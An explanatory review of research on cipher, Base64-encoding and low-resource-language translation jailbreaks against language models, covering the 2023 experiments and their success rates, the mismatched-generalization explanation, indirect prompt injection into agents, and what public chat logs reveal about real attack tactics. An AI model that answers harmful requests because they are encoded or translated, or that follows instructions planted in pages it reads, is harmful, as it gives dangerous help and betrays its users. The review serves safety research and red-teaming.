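# Whether cipher, encoding and low-resource translation attacks occur in real use of AI models

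## How encodings, ciphers and translation came to be used as attacks

AI companies train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply anyway. Many jailbreaks rely on argument or pretence. For example, the user might claim to be a novelist or ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. In other jailbreaks, the user keeps the content of the request but encodes it, puts it into cipher, or translates it into a language that is rare in the model's training data. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that these methods can get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They know much less about how often people use them outside research, and they disagree about what a model's failure on such an input means.

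*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls the plain harmful request the seed prompt and its rewritten version the attack prompt. It judges an attack by how much the rewriting raises the share of unsafe answers.

A model learns to refuse requests late in its training. It acquires most of its knowledge and skills in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous, largely unsorted collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. In safety training, people or other models compare possible answers to sensitive requests, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. If the request is for help with a crime, the preferred answer is a refusal. Red-teamers, who are testers that attack the model, then look for harmful requests that it still answers, and the developer trains the model on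 those too or puts filters around it. This process doesn't necessarily remove the underlying knowledge. The model has learned when to decline from examples, which, as far as outsiders can tell, were mostly in ordinary language, much of it English.

### The three transformations

An encoding is a public, reversible rewriting of text with no secret key. Base64, the most common encoding in this literature, lets any kind of data pass through systems that accept only a limited set of characters. A computer stores each letter of the word "tea" as a byte, a string of eight binary digits: 01110100 for t, 01100101 for e and 01100001 for a. Base64 joins the three bytes into a run of 24 digits and cuts it into four groups of six (011101, 000110, 010101 and 100001), which are 29, 6, 21 and 33 in decimal. The standard by Josefsson (2006), *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, assigns one printable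 character to every number from 0 to 63 (capitals, then small letters, then digits, then two symbols), so the three letters of "tea" become the four characters "dGVh". The phrase "make tea" has eight bytes, which is not a multiple of three, so the encoder fills out the last group with zeros and marks the gap with an equals sign, giving "bWFrZSB0ZWE=". Because anyone can reverse these steps, Josefsson warns that Base64 "does not provide any computational confidentiality".

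A cipher replaces or reorders characters to hide a text's meaning. The Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, m becomes p and a becomes d, so "make tea" becomes "pdnh whd". The shift is the key, and because there are only 25 useful shifts, the cipher has not been secure for centuries. This weakness doesn't matter in an attack on a model, because the model has to understand the request. An attacker therefore picks a cipher the model already knows, or explains the rule in the prompt, and hopes the disguised request gets past the safety training and the filters.

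A translation attack puts a harmful request into another language to avoid a refusal. In isiZulu, for example, "make tea" is "yenza itiye". Millions of people speak isiZulu, but it counts as a low-resource language because little text in it is available for training. A Zulu speaker who asks a question in isiZulu without trying to avoid a refusal is not carrying out an attack. Translation doesn't need a fixed rule, as ciphers and encodings do, and unlike Base64 it can lose or garble the meaning.

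*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, puts encodings, ciphers and translation in one category with altered characters and requests disguised as computer code. Other taxonomies use similarly broad categories, so a published percentage for "obfuscation" may include few attacks that use Base64.

### The experiments of 2023

Users of ChatGPT began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after its release, and early in 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted that talking to GPT-4 in Morse code also worked. That summer, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied jailbreaks systematically in *Jailbroken*. They tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming. They read the replies themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases.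 An on-topic answer counted as a successful attack even if it was inaccurate.

When the 32 requests were in plain text, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. When they were encoded in Base64 with an instruction to reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered eleven (34%) and Claude answered twelve (38%). When only the requests were encoded, the rates fell to 9% and 0%. The figure people usually quote for "the Base64 attack" is therefore for encoding both the request and the reply, and the test was so small that each request changes the result by three percentage points. Base64 was more effective when combined with other techniques, and the strongest such combination reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. But a popular role-play prompt without any encoding reached 75% on GPT-4 (and 0% on Claude, which Anthropic seems to have trained against harmful role play).

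A month later Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, extended the idea to a range of ciphers and character codes. In their framework, CipherChat, a preamble explains the cipher to the model and shows a few enciphered exchanges with unsafe answers. The harmful request follows in the same cipher, and a program deciphers the reply. The researchers tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 199 English requests about crime. GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers to the plain requests, but it gave them 73.4% of the time when the requests used a Caesar shift, 68.3% when letters were written as numeric ASCII codes, and 55.3% when the requests were in Morse code. (Morse and ASCII are encodings by the definition above; the paper calls them all ciphers.) Another instance of GPT-4 judged the answers, with 96.3% accuracy when checked against human judgement in this category.

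The control experiments in the same paper make these rates harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the unsafe examples in the preamble with harmless ones, the rate dropped to 25.6% for the Caesar shift, 39.7% for Morse and 2.0% for ASCII, so much of the effect came from the examples and not from the cipher. However, a variant that announced a cipher but kept the whole conversation in plain English scored 70.9%, close to the Caesar shift's original rate. Unsafe examples without any mention of ciphers scored only 1.0%. The announcement itself therefore appears to have had an effect, though exactly what it did is unclear.

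Translation attacks worked without a preamble. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but with 53% in isiZulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The rate was below 15% in every language with more training text. The headline figure of 79% is the share of instructions that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages, so it describes an attacker who tries all four and can tell which reply is useful. Yue Deng and colleagues reported a similar pattern across languages at about the same time.

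Yong and colleagues also ran the Base64 attack for comparison, and it succeeded on one of 520 instructions. Wei and colleagues had found a 34% success rate, but they used different requests and a different version of GPT-4, so the two results are not directly comparable. But Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against the attack, which was public by then.

Success rates from 2023 are no guide to current models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed obfuscation succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8, although *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) records some successes on each of seven other models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4% of plain harmful requests in English and 5.5% in Swahili.

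### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues attributed the success of these attacks to mismatched generalization, an explanation the other two groups adopted. Pretraining covers nearly every kind of text, so a large model learns some isiZulu as well as Base64 and Morse code. Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. The model may therefore understand a request in one of these forms without having learned to refuse it, and then answer it as it would any other. Wei and colleagues distinguished this from competing objectives, the failure in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, as many role-play jailbreaks do.

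The hypothesis implies that an attack of this kind succeeds at a rate of *r* × *c*, where *r* is the share of rewritten requests that the model understands and *c* is the share of those that it answers. The attack can fail on a weak model because *r* is low. This happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Base64 test, where 91% of its replies were unclear and 3% were harmful, whereas GPT-4 gave no unclear replies. Yuan and colleagues also found that ciphers using a random alphabet they had invented failed even after more than ten worked examples, presumably because nothing in pretraining had prepared the model for them.

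The translation results also look different when unclear replies are excluded. The attack succeeded 29% of the time in Hmong and 53% in isiZulu, but two thirds of the Hmong replies were unclear, and GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests outright. Excluding unclear replies, it engaged with 86% of requests in Hmong and 76% in isiZulu. The lower success rate in Hmong therefore reflects poor comprehension or poor machine translation, not a stronger safeguard. In one reply, GPT-4 misunderstood a request for a hacking "script" as a request about theatre. Hong and colleagues found the same problem in more recent models. In 20.3% of cases on the models they ran on their own machines, the model answered the plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it. The share was 4.2% on commercial models.

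If the hypothesis is right, models will become more vulnerable as they become more capable unless safety training keeps pace, because each new skill can let them understand requests in another form. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they guard.

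The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their safety training data and outsiders could not check which inputs it covered. Some results also fit the explanation poorly. In the CipherChat tests, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to ASCII-coded requests 96% of the time and gave no unsafe ones, so a model that can read an unusual format does not necessarily fail on it. The variant with no cipher used ordinary English, so its 70.9% looks more like a product of framing than of unfamiliar input. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety training overfits, working on the patterns it contains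 and failing beyond them. It tests this claim with compound attacks, which combine techniques that the model can resist one at a time.

### Constructed and naturally occurring shifts

Each of the 2023 experiments applied a rule to existing test prompts. In machine learning, a "shift" is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in testing or use. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of research on language processing, calls a shift "naturally occurring" when both sets of data arose without the experimenter's intervention, as with texts from different periods or populations. It calls a shift "generated" when someone designed one of the sets to have a particular property, such as causing the model to fail. "Constructed shift" is a plainer name for the kind a researcher creates by altering test prompts according to a rule.

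The distinction matters because a model's performance on one kind of shift may be a poor guide to its performance on the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 image-recognition models on artificially altered pictures and on unaltered pictures from new sources, and found that robustness to the alterations often brought little or no robustness to the new sources. The study did not test language models, but its result is a reason not to assume that their robustness carries over from one kind of shift to the other.

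Telling constructed shifts from naturally occurring ones requires looking at what people actually send to models, because the same text can be either. AdvBench in Base64 is clearly a constructed shift. So is AdvBench machine-translated into isiZulu, even though isiZulu is a natural language, and Yong and colleagues recommended further work with human translations and prompts from native speakers. A Zulu speaker's own question is a naturally occurring input. If fraudsters routinely sent their requests in Base64, the same string of characters would be part of how people use the model, and the shift would be naturally occurring.

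### Four places to look

The most obvious place to look for these attacks is ordinary chat, the prompts that people and programs send to a deployed model. Nearly all of it is harmless, including much of the Base64, because programmers work with encoded data. A search of chat logs for encoded strings will therefore find many that are not attacks.

Malicious accounts are a separate group, whose users a company or investigator has already linked to fraud, hacking or other abuse. These users have a practical goal and a reason to persist after a refusal, so their habits are better evidence of criminal demand than a random sample of chats. The records cover only users who were detected, through carelessness or bad luck.

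A third possibility arises with agents, AI systems that browse web pages, open files and take actions on a user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user places instructions in a page or document, expecting an agent to read and follow them. The attacker may encode the instructions as much to hide them from human readers as to get round the model's training. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested attacks that planted instructions in the files that agents consult. The plain version succeeded between 13.7% and 68.9% of the time, depending on the model, and obfuscating the harmful content did not raise the overall rate.

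The last setting is paid or competitive testing, which includes bug bounties (where a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws), contests and professional red-teaming. Ciphers are common here. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of them (68%) use ciphers. This shows that skilled people use ciphers when trying to beat a strong defence. The figure can't be used to estimate how common ciphers are in ordinary chat, because the researchers chose the 28 for their range of technique rather than sampling them from traffic.

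### A percentage of what?

Even within a single setting, the share of inputs that contain an attack depends on which inputs are counted. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack an Italian language model. The students produced 1,364 attack dialogues, of which the researchers labelled 139 as encoding or obfuscation, a broad category that includes misspellings and synonyms as well as Base64 and rare languages. As a hypothetical example, if these dialogues were the only jailbreak attempts among a million conversations on a public service, 10,000 of them harmful in aim, the 139 would make up about 10% of jailbreak attempts, 1.4% of harmful conversations and 0.014% of all conversations.

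| Denominator | Size | Share formed by the 139 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts (actual) | 1,364 | 10.2% |
| Harmful conversations (invented) | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| All conversations (invented) | 1,000,000 | 0.014% |

The same attacks make up one in ten attempts or one in seven thousand conversations, so they can be described as either common or negligible. The largest share is more than 700 times the smallest. Thirteen of the 139 dialogues worked, a success rate of 9.4% and the lowest of the seven families of technique in the exercise. Those thirteen make up 7% of the 185 attacks that succeeded by any method.

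Some "prevalence" figures are not based on any real traffic. The taxonomy behind the MLCommons benchmark gives each attack mechanism a prevalence value. Maple and colleagues explain that this value reflects how large a part the mechanism plays in the evidence used to build the taxonomy. A technique that appears often in academic papers can therefore have a high value even if no criminal has ever tried it.

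## Three views of what these attacks show

People would disagree about what developers should do even if they had an accurate count of encoded, enciphered and translated attacks. On the observed-use view, attackers mostly rely on plain methods, so safety work should focus on the inputs people actually send. On the worst-case view, the fact that an attack is rare now offers little reassurance, because attackers adapt and one success could do great damage. On the uneven-exposure view, unusual inputs are already part of ordinary use, but mainly among speakers of languages that developers neglect and in the material that agents read. These views overlap, and some works support more than one.

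### The observed-use view

The argument for this view is older than the 2023 experiments. Many published attacks on machine-learning models use gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. An attacker who can compute them can look for the smallest change that makes the model err. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore given the academic attacks low priority.

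Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from such altered inputs. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that have been known for decades and no sign that attackers had used gradients. But the data included only pages with uncertain results, so it would have missed any attack that the software confidently classified as harmless.

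The second premise is that an attacker picks the method that works with the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure this by the number of queries an attacker sends to the model, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on what they knew about phishing, and a fraudster in a hurry would presumably prefer the quicker method. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

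The third premise is that criminals attack a whole service, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers, some of which use no machine learning. A spammer has to get past all of them and may never learn which one stopped a message. By the same reasoning, a Base64 prompt that works on a bare model may still fail on a product with filters and account bans. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that developers will not build a countermeasure to an attack that is unlikely to occur. They also conclude that a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, because most attackers are in that group.

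*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. The same question about motive applies to the 2023 jailbreak experiments, since the researchers sent harmful requests to measure a success rate and had no use for the answers.

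Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) applied the argument to language models in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They found in about two million conversations that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, and proposed that developers concentrate on the jailbreaks people devise themselves instead of preparing for endless escalation. They suspect that academic research may be the only source of truly complex attacks, which makes publishing one risky. They also call the present balance "fragile". Their data cover only what users tried during the study period, and laypeople could copy a more sophisticated attack once a researcher had developed it.

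Encodings and translation are hard to place in this argument because they are unusual but easy to use. Anyone can convert text to Base64 with a free tool, and Yong and colleagues report that machine translation costs two US cents per thousand characters. Professional testers of AI products also say that breaking a system doesn't take gradients, but neither method requires them, so this is no reason to expect attackers to avoid Base64. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, they will use an encoding whenever a plain request fails and the encoded one succeeds. The claim that they seldom do so therefore has to rest on observation, which is difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the search for gradient attacks in the wild as a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is nearly impossible to supply, and they acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients.

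### The worst-case view

Supporters of the worst-case view begin with the size of the possible harm. In an invented example, 100,000 people a year attempt a petty fraud with a model's help, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $100, so the expected loss is $1 million. A single attempt a year at something that would do $1 billion of damage, with a 1% chance of success, has an expected loss of $10 million. That is ten times as much, although a sample of chat logs would probably not contain the attempt.

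Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a fuller model of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Theirs has a hypothetical developer estimate the yearly harm from one type of misuse as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage done by a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, so the integral is the average chance of success. How common the misuse is enters only through *a*.

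In this model, safeguards reduce harm by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 forbidden questions and can use five a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days. If getting round the safeguards takes another 30, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only on day 50, and many people will have given up by then. Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple recipe that works on any question. Everyone who reads it can avoid almost all of the 30-day delay. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share jailbreaks need not be the ones who misuse them. In a simulation with illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, which would leave time to respond. They acknowledge that this type of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause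 serious harm.

None of this is specific to ciphers, which matter in the model only if they reduce the time an attacker needs. The model also overlaps with the observed-use view. It accounts for costs, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, and its attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. The developer's red team only has to outmatch that novice.

The next premise is that attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate on a fixed set of known prompts, such as the 0.17% for fixed obfuscation on Opus 4.8, is therefore weak evidence of safety. But Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to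 know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their result doesn't show how many people would make that effort.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection about gradients. It accepts that a real attacker might not compute them, but assumes that such an attacker would instead try random changes and keep whichever worked best. Either kind of search could find the same weakness. However, the study gives no evidence of what criminals actually do.

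The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests safeguards, also expects attacks to change. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, since protection that is sufficient at release may not remain so as new jailbreaks develop. The institute's later report on two years of testing found that safeguards were improving but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, stronger safeguards force attackers towards more complex methods. If so, ciphers will be more common in later use than in logs from a period of weak safeguards.

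The last premise is that failure on Base64 reveals a general gap in training, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. They regarded jailbreaks as inherent in current training methods and listed many other inputs that exploit the gap, including synonyms and unusual output formats. On this account, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in Base64 fixes one of an unknown number of weaknesses, and the test is valuable for what it reveals about the others. Developers had said that safety training carries over from one language to another, but Wei and colleagues took the success of the Base64 attack as a reason for caution about how far it does. The premise of a general gap is what makes the worst-case view relevant to people who will never encounter an attacker, though the evidence for it is still indirect.

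### The uneven-exposure view

People can get past a model's safeguards by accident, just by writing in their own language, whereas both of the other views treat an odd-looking input as the work of an attacker. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the unintentional situation and distinguishes it from the intentional one, in which a malicious user chooses a language to get past the safeguards. The paper's opening example is a question about how to hide self-harm, which ChatGPT handled safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili. Someone in distress might well ask that question, and would be the person harmed by an unsafe answer.

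Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the English prompts. The rate averaged 3.6% across three languages with plentiful training text and 10.2% across three with little. One of the latter was Bengali, which has some 285 million native speakers. The researchers concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to come across harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

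That conclusion goes beyond what the test showed. The translations were natural, but the prompts came from red-teaming, and few Bengali speakers will ever send anything like most of them. The experiment measured how likely an unsafe answer is once someone has asked a harmful question. It did not examine how often real speakers ask such questions, which also affects how often they get unsafe answers. In the terms used earlier, this is still a constructed shift, though one much closer to real use than machine-translated AdvBench.

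Yong and colleagues, who cite an estimate of about 1.2 billion speakers of low-resource languages, connected this concern to the worst-case view. Weak support for these languages had long put their speakers at a disadvantage. Once translation became cheap, anyone with bad intentions could exploit the same weakness, which made it a risk to all users. The argument is attractive to developers who must justify the expense, because a single remedy would serve both groups, but it depends on attackers actually using translation.

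More recent evidence suggests that the 2023 attack has largely stopped working in its original form. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested five companies' models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and found that a single translated request was ineffective. Longer conversations still worked, with an average success rate of 59.8% using automated methods and 75.8% when native speakers conducted them. The study attributes the difference to the quality of the translation, but human testers may also be better at steering a conversation. Either way, people who speak the language are best placed to find the remaining weakness, as one would expect on the uneven-exposure view. The long conversations also succeeded in English, at rates between 52.7% and 83.6% depending on the model, so a large part of the weakness has nothing to do with language.

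The view also covers agents, because someone other than the user can write part of their input. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in a page or file that the agent reads. The user's own request may be ordinary, so a search of user prompts could miss the attack. Encoded attacks could therefore be rare in chat but common in the material that agents read. So far this is only a reason to look there, and examples from real pages and files are needed to show whether such attacks occur.

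### Five questions that divide the views

Each of the following questions has an answer that would oblige the supporters of a view to give something up.

1. **How often do these attacks appear in the records that exist?** If they turn out to be common, supporters of the observed-use view would have to drop the claim that attackers use plain means. Their rule of defending against what people send would survive, and would now require work on encodings. If the attacks are rare, supporters of the worst-case view would have to accept that they do little harm at present and that work on them is insurance, which has to compete with other uses of the same effort. An overall total can't settle the uneven-exposure view. Its supporters would be wrong if speakers of low-resource languages met unsafe answers no more often than English speakers did, and if encoded instructions were no more common in agents'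 reading than in chat.

2. **What can the records miss?** A program that searches for harmful words may not recognise them in cipher, and a careful criminal can run a model on a private machine. If such gaps are large, the absence of an attack from the logs means little and the observed-use view loses its main support. If they are small, supporters of the worst-case view can no longer appeal to attackers whom nobody has seen, and their case has to rest on the future. Good records that contained few unsafe exchanges in isiZulu or Bengali would also force supporters of the uneven-exposure view to admit that the weakness seldom reaches the people they are concerned about.

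3. **Do attackers switch to these methods when developers block simpler ones?** If they do, a policy of following observed inputs will always lag behind, because the inputs reflect the defences of the time. But a blocked user might instead reword the request, move to a model with weaker safeguards or give up. If that is what nearly everyone does, the argument from adaptation applies only to a few determined people, and the worst-case view has to rest on the damage those few could do. Ordinary speakers of isiZulu are not switching to anything, so their own exposure is unaffected. Without attackers who translate, though, Yong and colleagues' claim of a risk to all users would fail, and the case for better safeguards in those languages would rest on what their speakers are owed.

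4. **Are the answers useful?** The tests of 2023 mostly counted whether a model engaged with a request, and Wei and colleagues had only the impression that the answers were often informative. Yong and colleagues found GPT-4's translated answers less detailed than those it gave to an English role-play jailbreak. *The Language Barrier* (2024) likewise reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages draw harmful answers more often but relevant ones less often. If the answers are usually poor, a high success rate implies little danger, and supporters of the worst-case view would have to concede as much. For supporters of the uneven-exposure view, part of the safety problem would become a problem of bad service, although a garbled answer can still hurt someone in distress. If the answers are good, the economic argument turns against the observed-use view, since an encoding would then offer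 full value for very little effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model much worse at its task.

5. **Does failure on these inputs predict failure on others?** If models that fail on Base64 also tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs that people really send, then a test can be informative even though nobody uses the attack, and supporters of the observed-use view would have to make room for it. If there is no such connection, the worst-case view loses its claim about a general gap, and a failure on Base64 calls for a repair to Base64 and nothing more. Supporters of the uneven-exposure view would lose evidence as well, because they could not infer from machine-translated test prompts how a model treats a Zulu speaker's own questions.

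## What public chat logs contain

Only the AI companies can read ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Everyone else has to rely on a few collections published by researchers, chiefly LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try many models. WildChat comes from researchers who offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what people typed. Its first full version has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, has 4,743,336.

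Neither log is a fair sample of AI users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's users are probably more at home online than most people, and that heavy users dominate. They also had to consent twice to publication, so anyone planning a fraud had good reason to go elsewhere. But the service was anonymous, and *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that anonymous public platforms typically see more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones, though it gives no figures. The logs may therefore underrepresent criminals and overrepresent people who jailbreak a model out of curiosity.

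### Prompts that people shared

The first studies of jailbreaks outside the laboratory used prompts that people had posted for others to copy, not chat logs. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns, none of which is an encoding or a cipher. Seventy-six of the prompts (97%) used some form of pretending, such as a character for the model to play or an imaginary experiment. One prompt relied on translation, setting up a scenario in one language and getting past the refusal in another.

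Liu and colleagues suggest that translation was rare because the attacker had to know both languages, whereas anyone can invent a character. They asked ChatGPT forbidden questions with each of the 78 prompts, five times per question. Excluding two topics that ChatGPT did not restrict, the translation prompt worked in 129 of 150 attempts (86%), and the character role-plays worked 83% of the time. One prompt is thin evidence, but it is an example of a method that few people used even though it worked well.

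For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had given them. Because the sample consists of prompts that people chose to publish, partly in forums devoted to jailbreaking, the percentage can't be used to estimate how often people attack a model. The strategies they highlight include prompt injection (commands meant to override the model's instructions), privilege escalation (claims to a special mode or authority), deception, and virtualization (an imaginary setting). The jailbreaks were long, averaging 555 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

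Shen and colleagues also found that users could revive a jailbreak that had stopped working by changing some of its words, without using a cipher. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

Jailbreak prompt collections like these probably undercount encoding attacks. Prompt-sharing sites favour text that other users can paste, and Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as a general template with a slot for the question. A user who encodes a question in Base64 changes the question itself, so apart from any instructions to the model, they have no reusable text to share. They can only report that the method works, as Boaz Barak did for Morse code in 2023.

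Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, came closer to measuring prevalence by sampling 10,166 opening messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in March and April 2023. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic and 1.75%, or about 178, to be jailbreaks. They do not say how many of these used an encoding. Before labelling the messages, they removed "noisy" content, which might well have included any messages in Base64, and the few messages that were not in English.

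To save labour, the researchers also used Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, to select which messages to read. In the first stage, they counted 4,668 of 7,599 messages as harmless because of their low scores, without labelling them by hand. A trial suggested that this shortcut missed only one toxic message in 48. However, the trial counted only toxicity that human readers had noticed, so it may have missed toxic messages written in Base64, which few people can read by eye.

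In the study, OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, labelled only 10.5% of the jailbreaks in the test set as toxic, and Perspective, a similar tool, labelled 1.2%. More than 99% of the messages were in English, so the tools missed attacks in a language they could in principle process. Larger studies that followed used similar automatic tools to choose which conversations to examine.

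### The tactics in the logs

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat for attack methods that ordinary users had devised. They started with every single-exchange conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompts whose answers a second program, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. This left 16,854 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

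The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and drew up a list of 35 "seed" tactics. They gave the list to GPT-4, which went through all the prompts, picked out the plain request in each, and named the tactics that the user had wrapped around it. It could add new tactics as it went. The result was 105,438 instances, more than six per prompt, which a clustering program grouped by meaning into 5,688 kinds. The most common were these:

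| Tactic | Share | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious scenario | 15.5% | Sets the request in an invented situation |
| Assign personality | 8.8% | Gives the model a character inclined to comply |
| Enforce compliance | 8.2% | Orders the model to answer regardless |
| Leading sentence | 8.0% | Supplies the opening words of the answer |
| Irrelevant distractors | 7.0% | Adds details that cover up the request |
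| Code by pseudonym | 4.3% | Replaces sensitive words with other words |
| Nuanced expressions | 4.2% | Rephrases the request more softly |
| Objectify the character | 4.1% | Treats a character in the text as an object |

Seven other tactics, including nested requests and fixed output formats, had shares between 1.7% and 3.7%. None of the fifteen tactics is a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, nor is any of the seed tactics in the appendix to *WILDTEAMING at Scale*.

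Two entries involve coded language or translation, but their examples do not show cipher, encoding or translation attacks. The examples for "code by pseudonym" use euphemisms or placeholders, as when someone defines "Term 1" as a certain word and then uses the label in its place. The definition of the seed tactic behind this entry does mention coded language and encoding the request, and "coded language" is also one of the most frequent themes in the full collection. A harmless prompt in the same team's training data calls left-handed people "southpaws" and discrimination "handedness bias". A filter can process every word of such a prompt, although it may not detect what the words stand for. The example for nested requests asks for a translation into Dutch, but the translation is the task itself, not a way to disguise a forbidden request and avoid a refusal.

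The 16,854 prompts may have included ciphers even though the seed list doesn't. GPT-4 was told to propose a new tactic only if nothing similar was on the list, so it could have filed a prompt in real Base64 under coded language. The paper prints only a few of the 5,688 clusters as examples, and some of the rest may involve ciphers. But ciphers aren't among the leading tactics, as they presumably would be if they had been popular.

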